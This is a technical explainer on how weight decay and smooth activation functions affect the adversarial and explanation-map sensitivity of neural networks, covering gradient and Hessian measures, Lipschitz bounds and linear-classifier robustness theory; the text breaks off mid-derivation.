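# How weight decay and smooth activations affect the adversarial sensitivity of neural networks

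## Background: weights, activations and two kinds of adversarial sensitivity

The adversarial sensitivity of a neural network is the degree to which a small, deliberately chosen change to its input alters its behaviour. In the best-known case, an image classifier labels a photograph correctly but mislabels a copy that people cannot tell from the original. In a less familiar case, the label stays the same, but the network's gradient, which many tools use to explain the label, changes completely. Both kinds of sensitivity depend partly on how steeply the network's output rises or falls as the input changes, and how quickly that slope changes.

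Weight decay and the choice of activation function both affect this shape. Weight decay shrinks the network's parameters a little at every training step. The activation function is the non-linear function inside each unit, and it may have a sharp corner or a smooth bend. Practitioners usually choose both for other reasons, mainly accuracy on ordinary data.

### The network and its input gradient

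A feed-forward network passes an input x, a list of d numbers such as pixel intensities, through a series of layers. Layer l multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix W⁽ˡ⁾, adds a vector b⁽ˡ⁾, and applies an activation function σ to each entry of the result:

a⁽ˡ⁾ = W⁽ˡ⁾h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾,  h⁽ˡ⁾ = σ(a⁽ˡ⁾),  with h⁽⁰⁾ = x.

The entries of the matrices are the weights, and the entries of a⁽ˡ⁾ are the pre-activations. Convolutional layers fit the same formula, with matrices that have many zero or repeated entries. The last layer usually has no activation function. Its outputs are the logits z₁, …, z_K, one for each class, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and training lowers the cross-entropy loss −log p_y, where y is the correct class.

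The input gradient is the derivative of an output score, or of the loss, with respect to x. It has one entry per input feature, which gives the rate at which the score or loss changes when that feature alone changes. It matters which of the two one differentiates. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the gradient of the cross-entropy as

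∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1)∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ.

When the network is nearly certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so the expression is also close to 0, however steep the logits are.

### Activation functions with and without a corner

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero and is constant on either side, so a ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces joined at creases. Softplus, SiLU and GELU have roughly the same shape but no corner. Here, an activation function counts as smooth if its first derivative is continuous everywhere, which is the definition used in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2021).

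| Function | Formula | Value at −1 | Value at 0 | Value at 1 | Slope at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(x, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | jumps from 0 to 1 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (1/β) log(1 + exp(βx)) | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 0.5 |
| SiLU | x · sigmoid(x) | −0.27 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| GELU | x · Φ(x) | −0.16 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.5 |

Here sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The parameter β sets how closely softplus approximates ReLU, and softplus approaches ReLU as β goes to infinity. The gap is widest at zero, where it equals (log 2)/β, or about 0.69 for β = 1 and 0.069 for β = 10.

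SiLU is also known as Swish, although Swish strictly names a wider family, x · sigmoid(βx). This is SiLU at β = 1 and the straight line x/2 at β = 0, and it approaches ReLU as β grows very large. *Searching for Activation Functions* (Ramachandran, Zoph and Le, 2017) found Swish through an automated search over formulas, aimed at improving accuracy. Replacing ReLU with Swish raised one small network's accuracy on ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, by 0.9 percentage points. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced GELU and gives x · sigmoid(1.702x) as a fast approximation, so GELU is very nearly Swish with β = 1.702.

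### Weight decay and batch normalisation

Gradient descent lowers the loss L by moving each weight w a small distance against its gradient. Weight decay adds a pull towards zero:

w → w − α(∂L/∂w + λw),

where α is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. Regrouping the terms gives (1 − αλ)w − α∂L/∂w, so every step first multiplies the weight by a number slightly below 1. With α = 0.1 and λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴, common values for small image models, one step removes 0.005% of the weight. A weight on which the loss exerted no pull at all would lose about 39% of its size in 10,000 such steps. Other weights settle, roughly, where the pull of the loss balances the decay.

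Under plain stochastic gradient descent, this update is the same as adding an L2 penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², to the loss. The Adam optimiser, however, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size, and *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that the penalty then shrinks weights with large gradients less than others. AdamW, the paper's decoupled version, applies the decay outside that division, so every weight shrinks by the same fraction. A value of λ therefore means little unless the optimiser and learning rate are also given. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as typical for training language models with AdamW, 200 times the figure above.

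Many image networks also use batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in *Batch Normalization* (2015). During training, it shifts and rescales each pre-activation to mean 0 and variance 1 over the current batch of examples, then applies a learned scale and shift. After training, the means and variances stay fixed and the operation becomes a linear map, so the steepness of the finished network depends on both the weights and this rescaling.

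### Adversarial perturbations and how to find them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that hardly perceptible perturbations could make every network they studied misclassify images. They called the perturbed images "adversarial examples". Random noise is far less effective. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, perturbations averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still labeled about half of them correctly.

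That first paper already varied weight decay (λ) across three linear classifiers. As λ rose from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² to 1, the average distortion needed to reduce accuracy to zero rose from 0.062 to 0.1 to 0.14, but test error also rose, from 7.4% to 9.4% to 20%. Linear models have no curvature, so the comparison only tests the effect of steepness. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) then argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that near-linear behaviour is the main cause of adversarial sensitivity.

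To compare networks, one has to fix how large the perturbation δ may be. The ℓ2 norm of δ is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single entry. A budget ε allows every δ whose norm is at most ε, usually provided that x + δ is still a valid image. Experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, commonly use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel intensity. Each image has 3,072 entries, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget and an ℓ∞ budget allow quite different sets of perturbations, so robustness figures for one do not apply to the other.

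The standard search for a damaging δ is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Starting from x or a random point near it, the attack repeats the step

x′ → Π(x′ + η · sign(∇L(x′))),

where the gradient is with respect to the input, η is a step size, and Π moves any point that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed one. The sign appears because, for a small step under an ℓ∞ budget, the loss rises fastest when every entry moves by the full amount in the direction of its own gradient. Under an ℓ2 budget the step follows the gradient itself. "PGD-10" means ten such steps.

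Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. It is only as trustworthy as the attack, since a weak search misses perturbations that exist. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to reduce this problem. It combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximises the cross-entropy;
- the same method with a loss that stays unchanged when one multiplies all the logits by a constant;
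- FAB, a gradient-based attack of a different design;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the network's outputs.

When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers, robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but two, and by more than 10% for 13 of them. Measured robustness depends on the attack even for a network with no known fault. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 that scored 82.52% on clean images, 53.58% under PGD-10 and 48.51% under AutoAttack. A claimed gain of two or three points under PGD alone is therefore weak evidence of greater robustness.

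That network had gone through adversarial training, which remains one of the main defences. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for all the network's parameters and E for the average over the data. At each training step PGD approximates the inner maximum by finding a bad perturbation for every example in the batch, and an ordinary gradient step then lowers the loss at the perturbed inputs. If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss small, no allowed perturbation could fool the network on that data. PGD gives no such assurance, though Mądry and colleagues found that restarts from many random points ended at very similar loss values. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attack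 they tried.

### Two kinds of sensitivity

All of these attacks target the predicted class. Prediction sensitivity is how easily a bounded perturbation changes that class. For example, a classifier with two inputs and the score f(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ predicts class A when the score is positive and class B otherwise. At x = (0.50, 0.35) the score is 0.1, so the prediction is A. Moving each input by 0.02, to (0.48, 0.37), lowers the score to −0.04, and the prediction becomes B. The input gradient is (3, −4) at every input, so a small perturbation can change the prediction without changing the gradient.

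Gradient sensitivity is the amount by which the input gradient changes under a bounded perturbation, even when the prediction stays the same. Consider f(x) = 5 + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), again with class A for positive scores. At (0.51, 0.50) the score is 5.51 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.50, 0.51) the score is still 5.51, so the prediction is still A by a wide margin, but the gradient is (0, 1). Shifting each input by 0.01 crosses the line x₁ = x₂, where the second ReLU switches off, and all the apparent importance moves from the first feature to the second. If softplus with β = 10 replaces the second ReLU, the same shift changes the gradient only from about (0.525, 0.475) to (0.475, 0.525).

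This second kind matters because of explanation maps, which assign an importance to each input feature and are often computed from the input gradient. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, give the example of a doctor who uses such a map to see which part of a pathology image led a network to call it malignant, and perhaps to choose where to take a biopsy. If an indistinguishable image, also labelled malignant, yields a map that highlights another region, the map could mislead the doctor even though the label is correct. They therefore define an attack designed to change the map as much as possible without changing the predicted class, subject to an ℓ∞ limit on the perturbation.

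Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and steered the explanation maps towards chosen targets. For example, they gave a picture of a dog the map of a cat while barely changing the network's outputs. The maps can change even without an attacker. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, added random noise to CIFAR-10 images and found that the similarity between the original and new maps fell much faster than accuracy did. A network that withstands random noise may still fail against an optimised perturbation.

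### Curvature in the input and curvature in the weights

Both sensitivities concern derivatives with respect to the input, whereas training uses derivatives with respect to the weights. Papers use the terms "curvature", "sharpness" and "flatness" for both, but the second derivatives with respect to the input and the weights can differ greatly at the same point. For the loss L = (wx − y)², with one weight w and one input x, the second derivative is 2x² with respect to w and 2w² with respect to x. At w = 10 and x = 0.1, these are 0.02 and 200.

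Curvature in the weights also depends on how the function is parameterised. If we multiply the first layer's weights and biases in a two-layer ReLU network by 10 and divide the second layer's weights by 10, the network still computes the same function. Its derivatives with respect to the input don't change, but the second derivatives with respect to individual first-layer weights fall by a factor of 100, and those for the second layer rise by the same factor. Poschl (2025), in *The Curvature Rate λ*, gives this dependence as a reason to measure curvature in the input instead.

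Researchers have studied weight-space sharpness in its own right, including in adversarially trained networks, as in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021). Deriving a guarantee about perturbed inputs from a flatness measure requires further argument, which can fail. In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) examined a robustness certificate based on the flatness of a network's last layer. In one case, at a minimum of the training loss, the loss rose by more than 210 times what the certificate's formula allowed. The formula omits the slope of the loss at individual examples, which can be nonzero even when the average slope over the training set is zero.

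## Measures of steepness and curvature

The measures below apply to a scalar function f of the input, which may be a single logit, the difference between two logits, or the loss. For a smooth f and a small perturbation δ, the second-order Taylor expansion separates steepness from curvature:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)ᵀδ + ½ δᵀH(x)δ.

The input gradient ∇f(x) gives the slope at x. The input Hessian H(x), the d × d matrix of second derivatives ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, describes how the slope changes near x.

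### The input gradient norm

The simplest measure of steepness is the norm of the input gradient, which takes one backward pass to compute. Which norm to use depends on the perturbation budget. If the perturbation δ has an ℓ2 norm of at most ε, the linear term ∇fᵀδ can reach ε‖∇f‖₂. Under an ℓ∞ budget, each entry of δ can be as large as ε in absolute value, so the term can reach ε‖∇f‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

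Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. It was 3,013 for a normally trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and 57 for an adversarially trained one. For Swin-B, a vision transformer, the figures were 3,892 and 37. In the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the norm was also higher on more vulnerable images, averaging 87 where the PGD-10 attack succeeded and 12 where it failed.

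But the norm describes the slope only at the point itself, and the loss gradient nearly vanishes when the network is very confident. In the same measurements, the normally trained ResNet-50 withstood PGD-10 on 0.25% of images, and the gradient norm on these images averaged just 0.03. Those images were probably still vulnerable, because AutoAttack, which includes attacks that do not depend on that gradient, reduced accuracy to zero.

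### Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant bounds steepness over a whole region. A function f is K-Lipschitz on a region if |f(u) − f(v)| ≤ K‖u − v‖ for all u and v in it, and its Lipschitz constant is the smallest such K. The global constant covers all inputs, while a local constant covers a neighbourhood of one input. For a differentiable f on a convex region, the constant equals the largest gradient norm in that region (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*), because the change in f between two points is the slope added up along the straight line joining them. ReLU networks have no gradient at a crease, so one uses the limits of the gradients at nearby points instead. For a network with several outputs, the Jacobian, the matrix of all the outputs' derivatives, replaces the gradient, and its spectral norm, the most it can stretch a unit vector, replaces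 the gradient norm.

Virmaux and Scaman proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, even for two-layer ReLU networks. With three layers, even approximating it within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. This follows from work by Froese and colleagues, which *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends. Researchers therefore use the largest gradient norm at a sample of inputs as a lower bound and the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants as an upper bound.

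*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) reports lower and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant. In a toy problem with two inputs and three classes, the lower bound was 135.8 and the upper bound was 389.1. The true value was about 144.2, estimated from a dense sample of a million points. The lower bound came close because the function was steepest near the decision boundary, which ran close to the training points. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude, which makes the upper bound useless as an estimate.

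The lower bound does not limit how steep the network can be, because a steeper point may lie between the samples. Khromov and Singh looked for such points in a smaller network, ResNet-18, by blending the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms, and the norms rose by less than a factor of two. Evaluating the bound once on all of ImageNet takes almost as much computation as training ResNet-50.

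Restricting the region can tighten an upper bound. Layer by layer, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) works out which pre-activations the inputs in a given ball can produce, then narrows the range of slopes that each activation function can have. For instance, a ReLU that stays off throughout the ball has slope 0 there, whereas a global bound must allow any slope from 0 to 1.

### Norms of the input Hessian

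The Hessian is symmetric, so it has d real eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d, each of which is the second derivative of f along its own eigenvector. Three summaries are common:

- The Frobenius norm, ‖H‖_F = √(Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ²) = √(Σᵢ λᵢ²), combines the bending in all directions.
- The spectral norm, ‖H‖₂ = maxᵢ |λᵢ|, is the bending in the single worst direction.
- The largest eigenvalue, maxᵢ λᵢ, is the strongest upward bending. It equals the spectral norm only if no downward bending is stronger.

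The Frobenius norm is at least as large as the spectral norm and at most √d times as large, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image. When f is the loss, only upward curvature helps an attacker, but neither norm depends on the sign of the curvature.

*Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) studies the loss as a function of the input, because plots of the loss against the weights looked alike for a robust and a non-robust network. It describes the size of an eigenvalue as one over the radius of the circle that best fits the surface in the eigenvector's direction. This is exact only where the slope is zero. In one dimension, the curvature of a graph is |f″|/(1 + f′²)^(3/2), so where the graph is steep, its curvature is smaller than |f″|.

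An ImageNet input of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, and its Hessian has about 23 billion. Computing the matrix exactly takes one backward pass per input entry. In their 2020 paper on robust explanations, Dombrowski and colleagues estimate its Frobenius norm instead:

1. Draw a random vector v whose entries are independent standard normal numbers.
2. Compute ∇f(x) with one backward pass, and take the scalar vᵀ∇f(x).
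3. Differentiate that scalar with respect to x in a second backward pass. Since v is a constant, the result is Hv.
4. Square the length of Hv, and average over several draws of v.

The average converges to ‖H‖_F². To see why, write

E‖Hv‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ Hᵢⱼ Hᵢₖ E[vⱼvₖ].

The expectation E[vⱼvₖ] is 1 when j = k and 0 otherwise, so the expression reduces to Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ². A single draw can be far from this value. If H is diagonal with entries 2 and −4, one draw gives 4v₁² + 16v₂², which averages 20 but can be any non-negative number.

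Power iteration uses the same Hessian-vector products to estimate the spectral norm ‖H‖₂. It repeatedly replaces v with Hv/‖Hv‖, which turns v towards the directions with the largest |λᵢ|, so ‖Hv‖ approaches ‖H‖₂.

### Curvature relative to slope

Multiplying f by 10 multiplies both its gradient and its Hessian by 10. A network with small gradients will therefore tend to have a small Hessian too, whether or not it is closer to linear. To separate the two properties, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, define the normalised curvature

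C(x) = ‖H(x)‖₂ / (‖∇f(x)‖₂ + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero and has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.

Their measurements on the test set of CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, show that curvature can fall sharply without a fall in steepness. For a normally trained ResNet-18, the average gradient norm of the loss was 19.7, the Hessian norm 6,062 and the normalised curvature 271. Penalising the gradient norm during training lowered all three, to 8.9, 777 and 89. The low-curvature design that the paper proposes gave 22.0, 1,144 and 70, so it was slightly steeper than the normal network but had about a quarter of its normalised curvature. The normalised curvature C can be low at any slope, and where the gradient almost vanishes, it can become very large or depend mainly on ε.

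Dombrowski and colleagues used principal curvatures, a concept from differential geometry, in their 2019 paper on manipulated explanations, because an attack that changes the gradient while holding the output fixed moves along a surface of constant output, {x : f(x) = c}. With two inputs, this surface is a contour line, as on a map. The unit normal n = ∇f/‖∇f‖ is perpendicular to the surface and gives the same relative feature importances as the gradient.

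If the surface is curved, n tilts as one moves along it. The Weingarten map takes a direction of travel u and returns the rate of tilt, with a minus sign by convention. The second fundamental form takes two directions u and v along the surface and returns the part of the tilt that points along v. Differentiating n gives, up to the sign,

II(u, v) = vᵀHu / ‖∇f‖.

The d − 1 eigenvalues of this form are the principal curvatures. On a sphere of radius r, each has absolute value 1/r.

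The formula also shows that no principal curvature can exceed ‖H‖₂/‖∇f‖₂, which is the normalised curvature without ε. The principal curvatures can be much smaller, because they leave out bending in the direction of the gradient. For example, exp(x₁) has straight contour lines in the plane, so its principal curvature is zero even though its slope changes quickly with x₁.

### Local linearity error

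Gradients and Hessians describe f in an infinitesimal neighbourhood, and a perturbation budget is not infinitesimal. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, therefore measure how badly the slope at x predicts the loss anywhere within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |f(x + δ) − f(x) − ∇f(x)ᵀδ|.

By the triangle inequality, an allowed δ can change the loss by at most |∇f(x)ᵀδ| + γ(ε, x). The definition of γ doesn't use second derivatives, so it also applies to ReLU networks. Qin and colleagues search for the maximum with 50 steps of PGD. That search can miss a larger gap, so the measured γ is a lower bound on the true value.

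In wide residual networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, γ was around 10 when training used one or two PGD steps and around 0.1 when it used four or more. Training with one or two steps had produced a loss surface so irregular that the gradient at x poorly predicted the loss nearby, which is a form of gradient masking. A small γ does not imply robustness, since a linear function has γ = 0 however steep it is.

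### A worked example

For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + x₁² − 2x₂² has gradient (4 + 2x₁, 3 − 4x₂), which equals (4, 3) at the origin. Its Hessian is diagonal with entries 2 and −4 everywhere. The norm of the gradient grows without limit with distance from the origin, so f has no finite global Lipschitz constant. The table gives the local Lipschitz constant and the linearity error for a disc of radius 0.1 centred at the origin.

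| Measure | Calculation for f | f | 10f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (ℓ2) | √(4² + 3²) | 5 | 50 |
| Local Lipschitz constant | largest gradient norm in the disc | 5.29 | 52.9 |
| Frobenius norm of H | √(2² + 4²) | 4.47 | 44.7 |
| Spectral norm of H | larger of 2 and 4 | 4 | 40 |
| Largest eigenvalue of H | larger of 2 and −4 | 2 | 20 |
| Normalised curvature (ε ≈ 0) | 4/5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Principal curvature (absolute value) | 1.84/5 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
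| Local linearity error | ½ · 4 · 0.1² | 0.02 | 0.2 |

A contour line in the plane has one principal curvature. The line's direction at the origin is u = (3, −4)/5, and uᵀHu = (2 · 9 − 4 · 16)/25 = −1.84.

If the sign of f decides the class, f and 10f make the same predictions, so the same perturbations fool both. Yet six of the eight measures differ by a factor of 10 between the two. Comparing gradient or Hessian norms between networks therefore means little unless their outputs are on similar scales.

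Changing the units of the input affects even the two measures that stayed the same. Recording pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides gradient norms, normalised curvatures and principal curvatures by 255, and Hessian norms by 255².

### Training data and test data

Scale also matters when comparing one network on different data. Srinivas and colleagues computed the gradient norm, Hessian norm and normalised curvature of the loss on training and test images, apparently for the same ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100 setting as above. For the normally trained network, the relative difference was 11.75 for the gradient norm and 12.28 for the Hessian norm, but only 0.025 (2.5%) for normalised curvature. (The printed formula divides by the test value, but that cannot give a difference above 1 when the test value is larger, so the divisor must be the training value.) The test gradient and Hessian norms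 were thus roughly 13 times as large as the training norms. For the low-curvature networks, normalised curvature differed by 13% to 15%, still far less than the other two measures.

Srinivas and colleagues leave the cause open, but the form of the cross-entropy loss suggests one. With two classes, let m be the correct logit minus the other logit, and q the probability the network gives to the wrong class. The gradient of the loss is −q∇m, and its Hessian is

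q(1 − q)∇m∇mᵀ − q∇²m.

Training drives q towards zero on the training images, and both expressions shrink with it. The common factor q cancels in the ratio. On this account, much of the gap reflects the network's greater confidence on images it has fitted, and the logits need not be any flatter there. Gradient norms measured on training data can therefore badly understate those on new data.

Normalised curvature does not change when the function being differentiated is rescaled, so it matters whether that function is the loss or a logit. Where m is linear, the normalised curvature of the loss is (1 − q)‖∇m‖. Multiplying every logit by 10 would then raise this curvature about tenfold for a confidently classified image, without changing any prediction.

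### ReLU networks and their linear regions

A ReLU network is linear between its creases, so the Hessian of a logit is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the creases. The gradient can still jump at a crease, as in the earlier example with two ReLUs. The Hessian of the loss keeps the term from the softmax.

ReLU's curvature is concentrated at zero, as can be seen from its smooth approximation, softplus. The second derivative of softplus is a bump centred on zero. As β grows, the bump becomes taller and narrower, but the area under it stays at 1 because the slope still rises from 0 to 1. In the limit, the bump becomes a Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike of area 1, which Dombrowski and colleagues use as the second derivative of ReLU in their 2020 paper.

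The 2019 attack on explanation maps by Dombrowski and colleagues has to differentiate the gradient, but in a ReLU network that derivative is zero. They therefore optimised the perturbation on a softplus copy of the network and then tested it on the ReLU original. Srinivas and colleagues gave their "standard" network softplus activations with β = 1,000, which behave almost like ReLU but have a defined curvature.

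Researchers can also count the linear regions, the pieces of input space on which the network is linear. Exact counts are infeasible for large networks, so researchers usually count the regions along a line through input space. Checking which units are on at equally spaced points can miss small regions. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, instead compute the distance to the next region boundary along the line, step just past it and repeat.

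Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, estimate the density of creases around a single input x. They place points at distance r from x in both directions along several random perpendicular axes, pass them through the network, and count the units whose pre-activation differs in sign between points. Each such unit has a crease in the neighbourhood of x. The radius has to be small because the layers distort this neighbourhood. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the distortion stayed low for r up to 0.014 but grew almost exponentially with depth at larger radii.

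Using this estimate, Humayun and colleagues tracked a small ReLU network through 100,000 training steps on 1,000 MNIST images. After about 10,000 steps, the density of creases near the data began its final decline, creases gathered around the decision boundary, and accuracy under PGD attacks began to rise. The timing suggests a link between the changes in the creases and the rise in accuracy, but does not establish that one caused the other.

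Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, put the idea on a firmer footing. They add a little Gaussian noise to the biases, which shifts the creases, and define local complexity (LC) as the expected density of creases, averaged over the data. It is approximately

LC ≈ Σᵢ E[ ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖₂ · ρᵢ(zᵢ(x)) · 1{unit i can affect the output at x} ],

where zᵢ is the pre-activation of unit i before the bias, ρᵢ is the probability density of the threshold at which the unit switches on, and the last factor is 1 or 0. A unit contributes most when zᵢ is steep and close to its threshold.

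Patel and Montúfar then prove that, apart from correction terms, the network's average gradient norm is at most a constant times the local complexity times the largest Lipschitz constant of the layers that follow any given layer. Few creases near the data therefore imply gentle slopes only if those later layers are not too steep. In their experiments, local complexity was typically lower in networks trained with larger weight decay, but they caution that its relation to the gradient norm during training can be more complicated than the bound suggests.

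A crease where the slope barely changes adds as much to a count or density of linear regions as a sharp one does. Gamba and colleagues propose measuring absolute deviation instead. They integrate, along the line between two data points, the gap between the network's output and a straight-line interpolation of its values at the two ends. They compared the measures on ResNet-18 networks of increasing width, trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. The density of linear regions rose steadily with width. Beyond the width at which the networks could fit all the training labels, absolute deviation fell along with test error, so the wider networks had more creases but were closer to linear between data points.

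## How weight decay limits steepness and curvature

In a linear classifier, the weights are the input gradient, so penalizing their size penalizes steepness. In a deep network, the layers' weights multiply together, and weight size is linked to steepness through upper bounds that contain the norm of each layer. These bounds correctly predict the direction of the effect but rarely its size, and the link doesn't hold for some common network designs.

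### Linear classifiers and robust optimisation

Let f(x) = wᵀx + b, with labels y = +1 or −1 and the sign of f as the prediction. The margin y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is correct. A perturbation δ changes it by y·wᵀδ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |wᵀδ| ≤ ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality when δ lies along w. The worst perturbation of ℓ2 norm ε is therefore δ = −εy·w/‖w‖₂, which gives

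y·f(x + δ) = y·f(x) − ε‖w‖₂.

When the ℓ∞ norm of δ is limited to ε, the worst perturbation is δ = −εy·sign(w), which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. For any norm, the worst perturbation of size ε lowers the margin by ε times the dual norm of w, which is the largest value of wᵀδ over all δ of norm 1. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

Weight decay penalises the ℓ2 norm, so it matches an ℓ2 perturbation budget but not an ℓ∞ one. It penalises all weight vectors with ℓ2 norm 1 equally, but the margin they can lose to an ℓ∞ perturbation depends on their ℓ1 norm. For CIFAR-10 images, a vector with a single nonzero entry has an ℓ1 norm of 1 and can lose 0.031 of margin under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, while one with equal weight on all 3,072 entries has an ℓ1 norm of 55 and can lose 1.74. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, observed this mismatch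 in a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. With the same coefficient, error under an ℓ∞ attack was 43% with an ℓ1 penalty and 64% with an ℓ2 penalty.

For support vector machines, weight penalties and robustness are formally equivalent. These linear classifiers minimise the hinge loss, max(1 − y·f(x), 0), plus a penalty on w. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that minimising

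c‖w‖₂ + Σᵢ max(1 − yᵢ(wᵀxᵢ + b), 0)

is the same problem as minimising the worst-case hinge loss, without any penalty, when an adversary may shift the training points by amounts whose ℓ2 norms add up to at most c. The proof has two halves. The hinge loss has slope at most 1, so a shift δᵢ raises the loss on point i by at most ‖δᵢ‖₂‖w‖₂, and all the shifts together raise the total by at most c‖w‖₂. The adversary can also reach that amount. If no line separates the classes, at least one point lies on the wrong side, where the slope is exactly 1, and spending the whole budget there adds c‖w‖₂. For other norms the penalty uses the dual of the norm that measures the shifts.

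The theorem requires that the training data not be separable and that the adversary have one budget for the entire training set. Researchers studying adversarial perturbations usually give each image its own budget. If each of m points can move by c, the total shift can reach mc, and the corresponding penalty coefficient can be as large as mc. An ordinary weight penalty therefore guards against a much weaker adversary than the usual one.

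With a separate budget for each example, the norm moves inside the loss. For linear regression with squared error, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, show that the worst-case loss on an example is (|r| + ε‖w‖\*)², where r is the prediction error and ‖w‖\* the dual norm. Multiplying out gives

r² + 2ε|r|·‖w‖\* + ε²‖w‖\*².

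Under an ℓ2 budget, the last term is the ridge regression penalty, which is weight decay for a linear model. The middle term has no counterpart in weight decay, because it grows with the error on each example. Even so, on data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, Ribeiro and colleagues found that adversarial training under an ℓ2 budget gave coefficients that resembled those of ridge regression, except that a large enough budget drove all of them to exactly zero. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the coefficients were almost the same as those from lasso, which penalises the ℓ1 norm.

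Shrinking w does not by itself make a classifier more robust. Halving w and b halves the margin and the loss of margin alike, and the boundary stays where it was. Weight decay has to change the direction of w, and Galloway and colleagues explain how it can. They write wᵀx + b = ‖w‖₂·d(x), where d(x) is the signed distance from x to the boundary. The logistic loss is then

log(1 + exp(−‖w‖₂ · y·d(x))).

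Adversarial training replaces y·d(x) with y·d(x) − ε in the loss, which is equivalent to moving every point towards the wrong side of the boundary. Weight decay instead lowers ‖w‖₂, the factor that multiplies y·d(x). When this factor is large, points well inside their own class add almost nothing to the loss, and the few points near or beyond the boundary determine w. When it is small, the loss is close to the straight line log 2 − ½‖w‖₂·y·d(x), so its slope is nearly the same for every point. For classes of equal size, w then points along the difference between the two class means. In the experiment on 3s and 7s, training with ℓ2 decay produced a w near the average 3 minus the average 7.

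### The product bound on the gradient

Now let g be one output of a network with L layers. By the chain rule, its input gradient is

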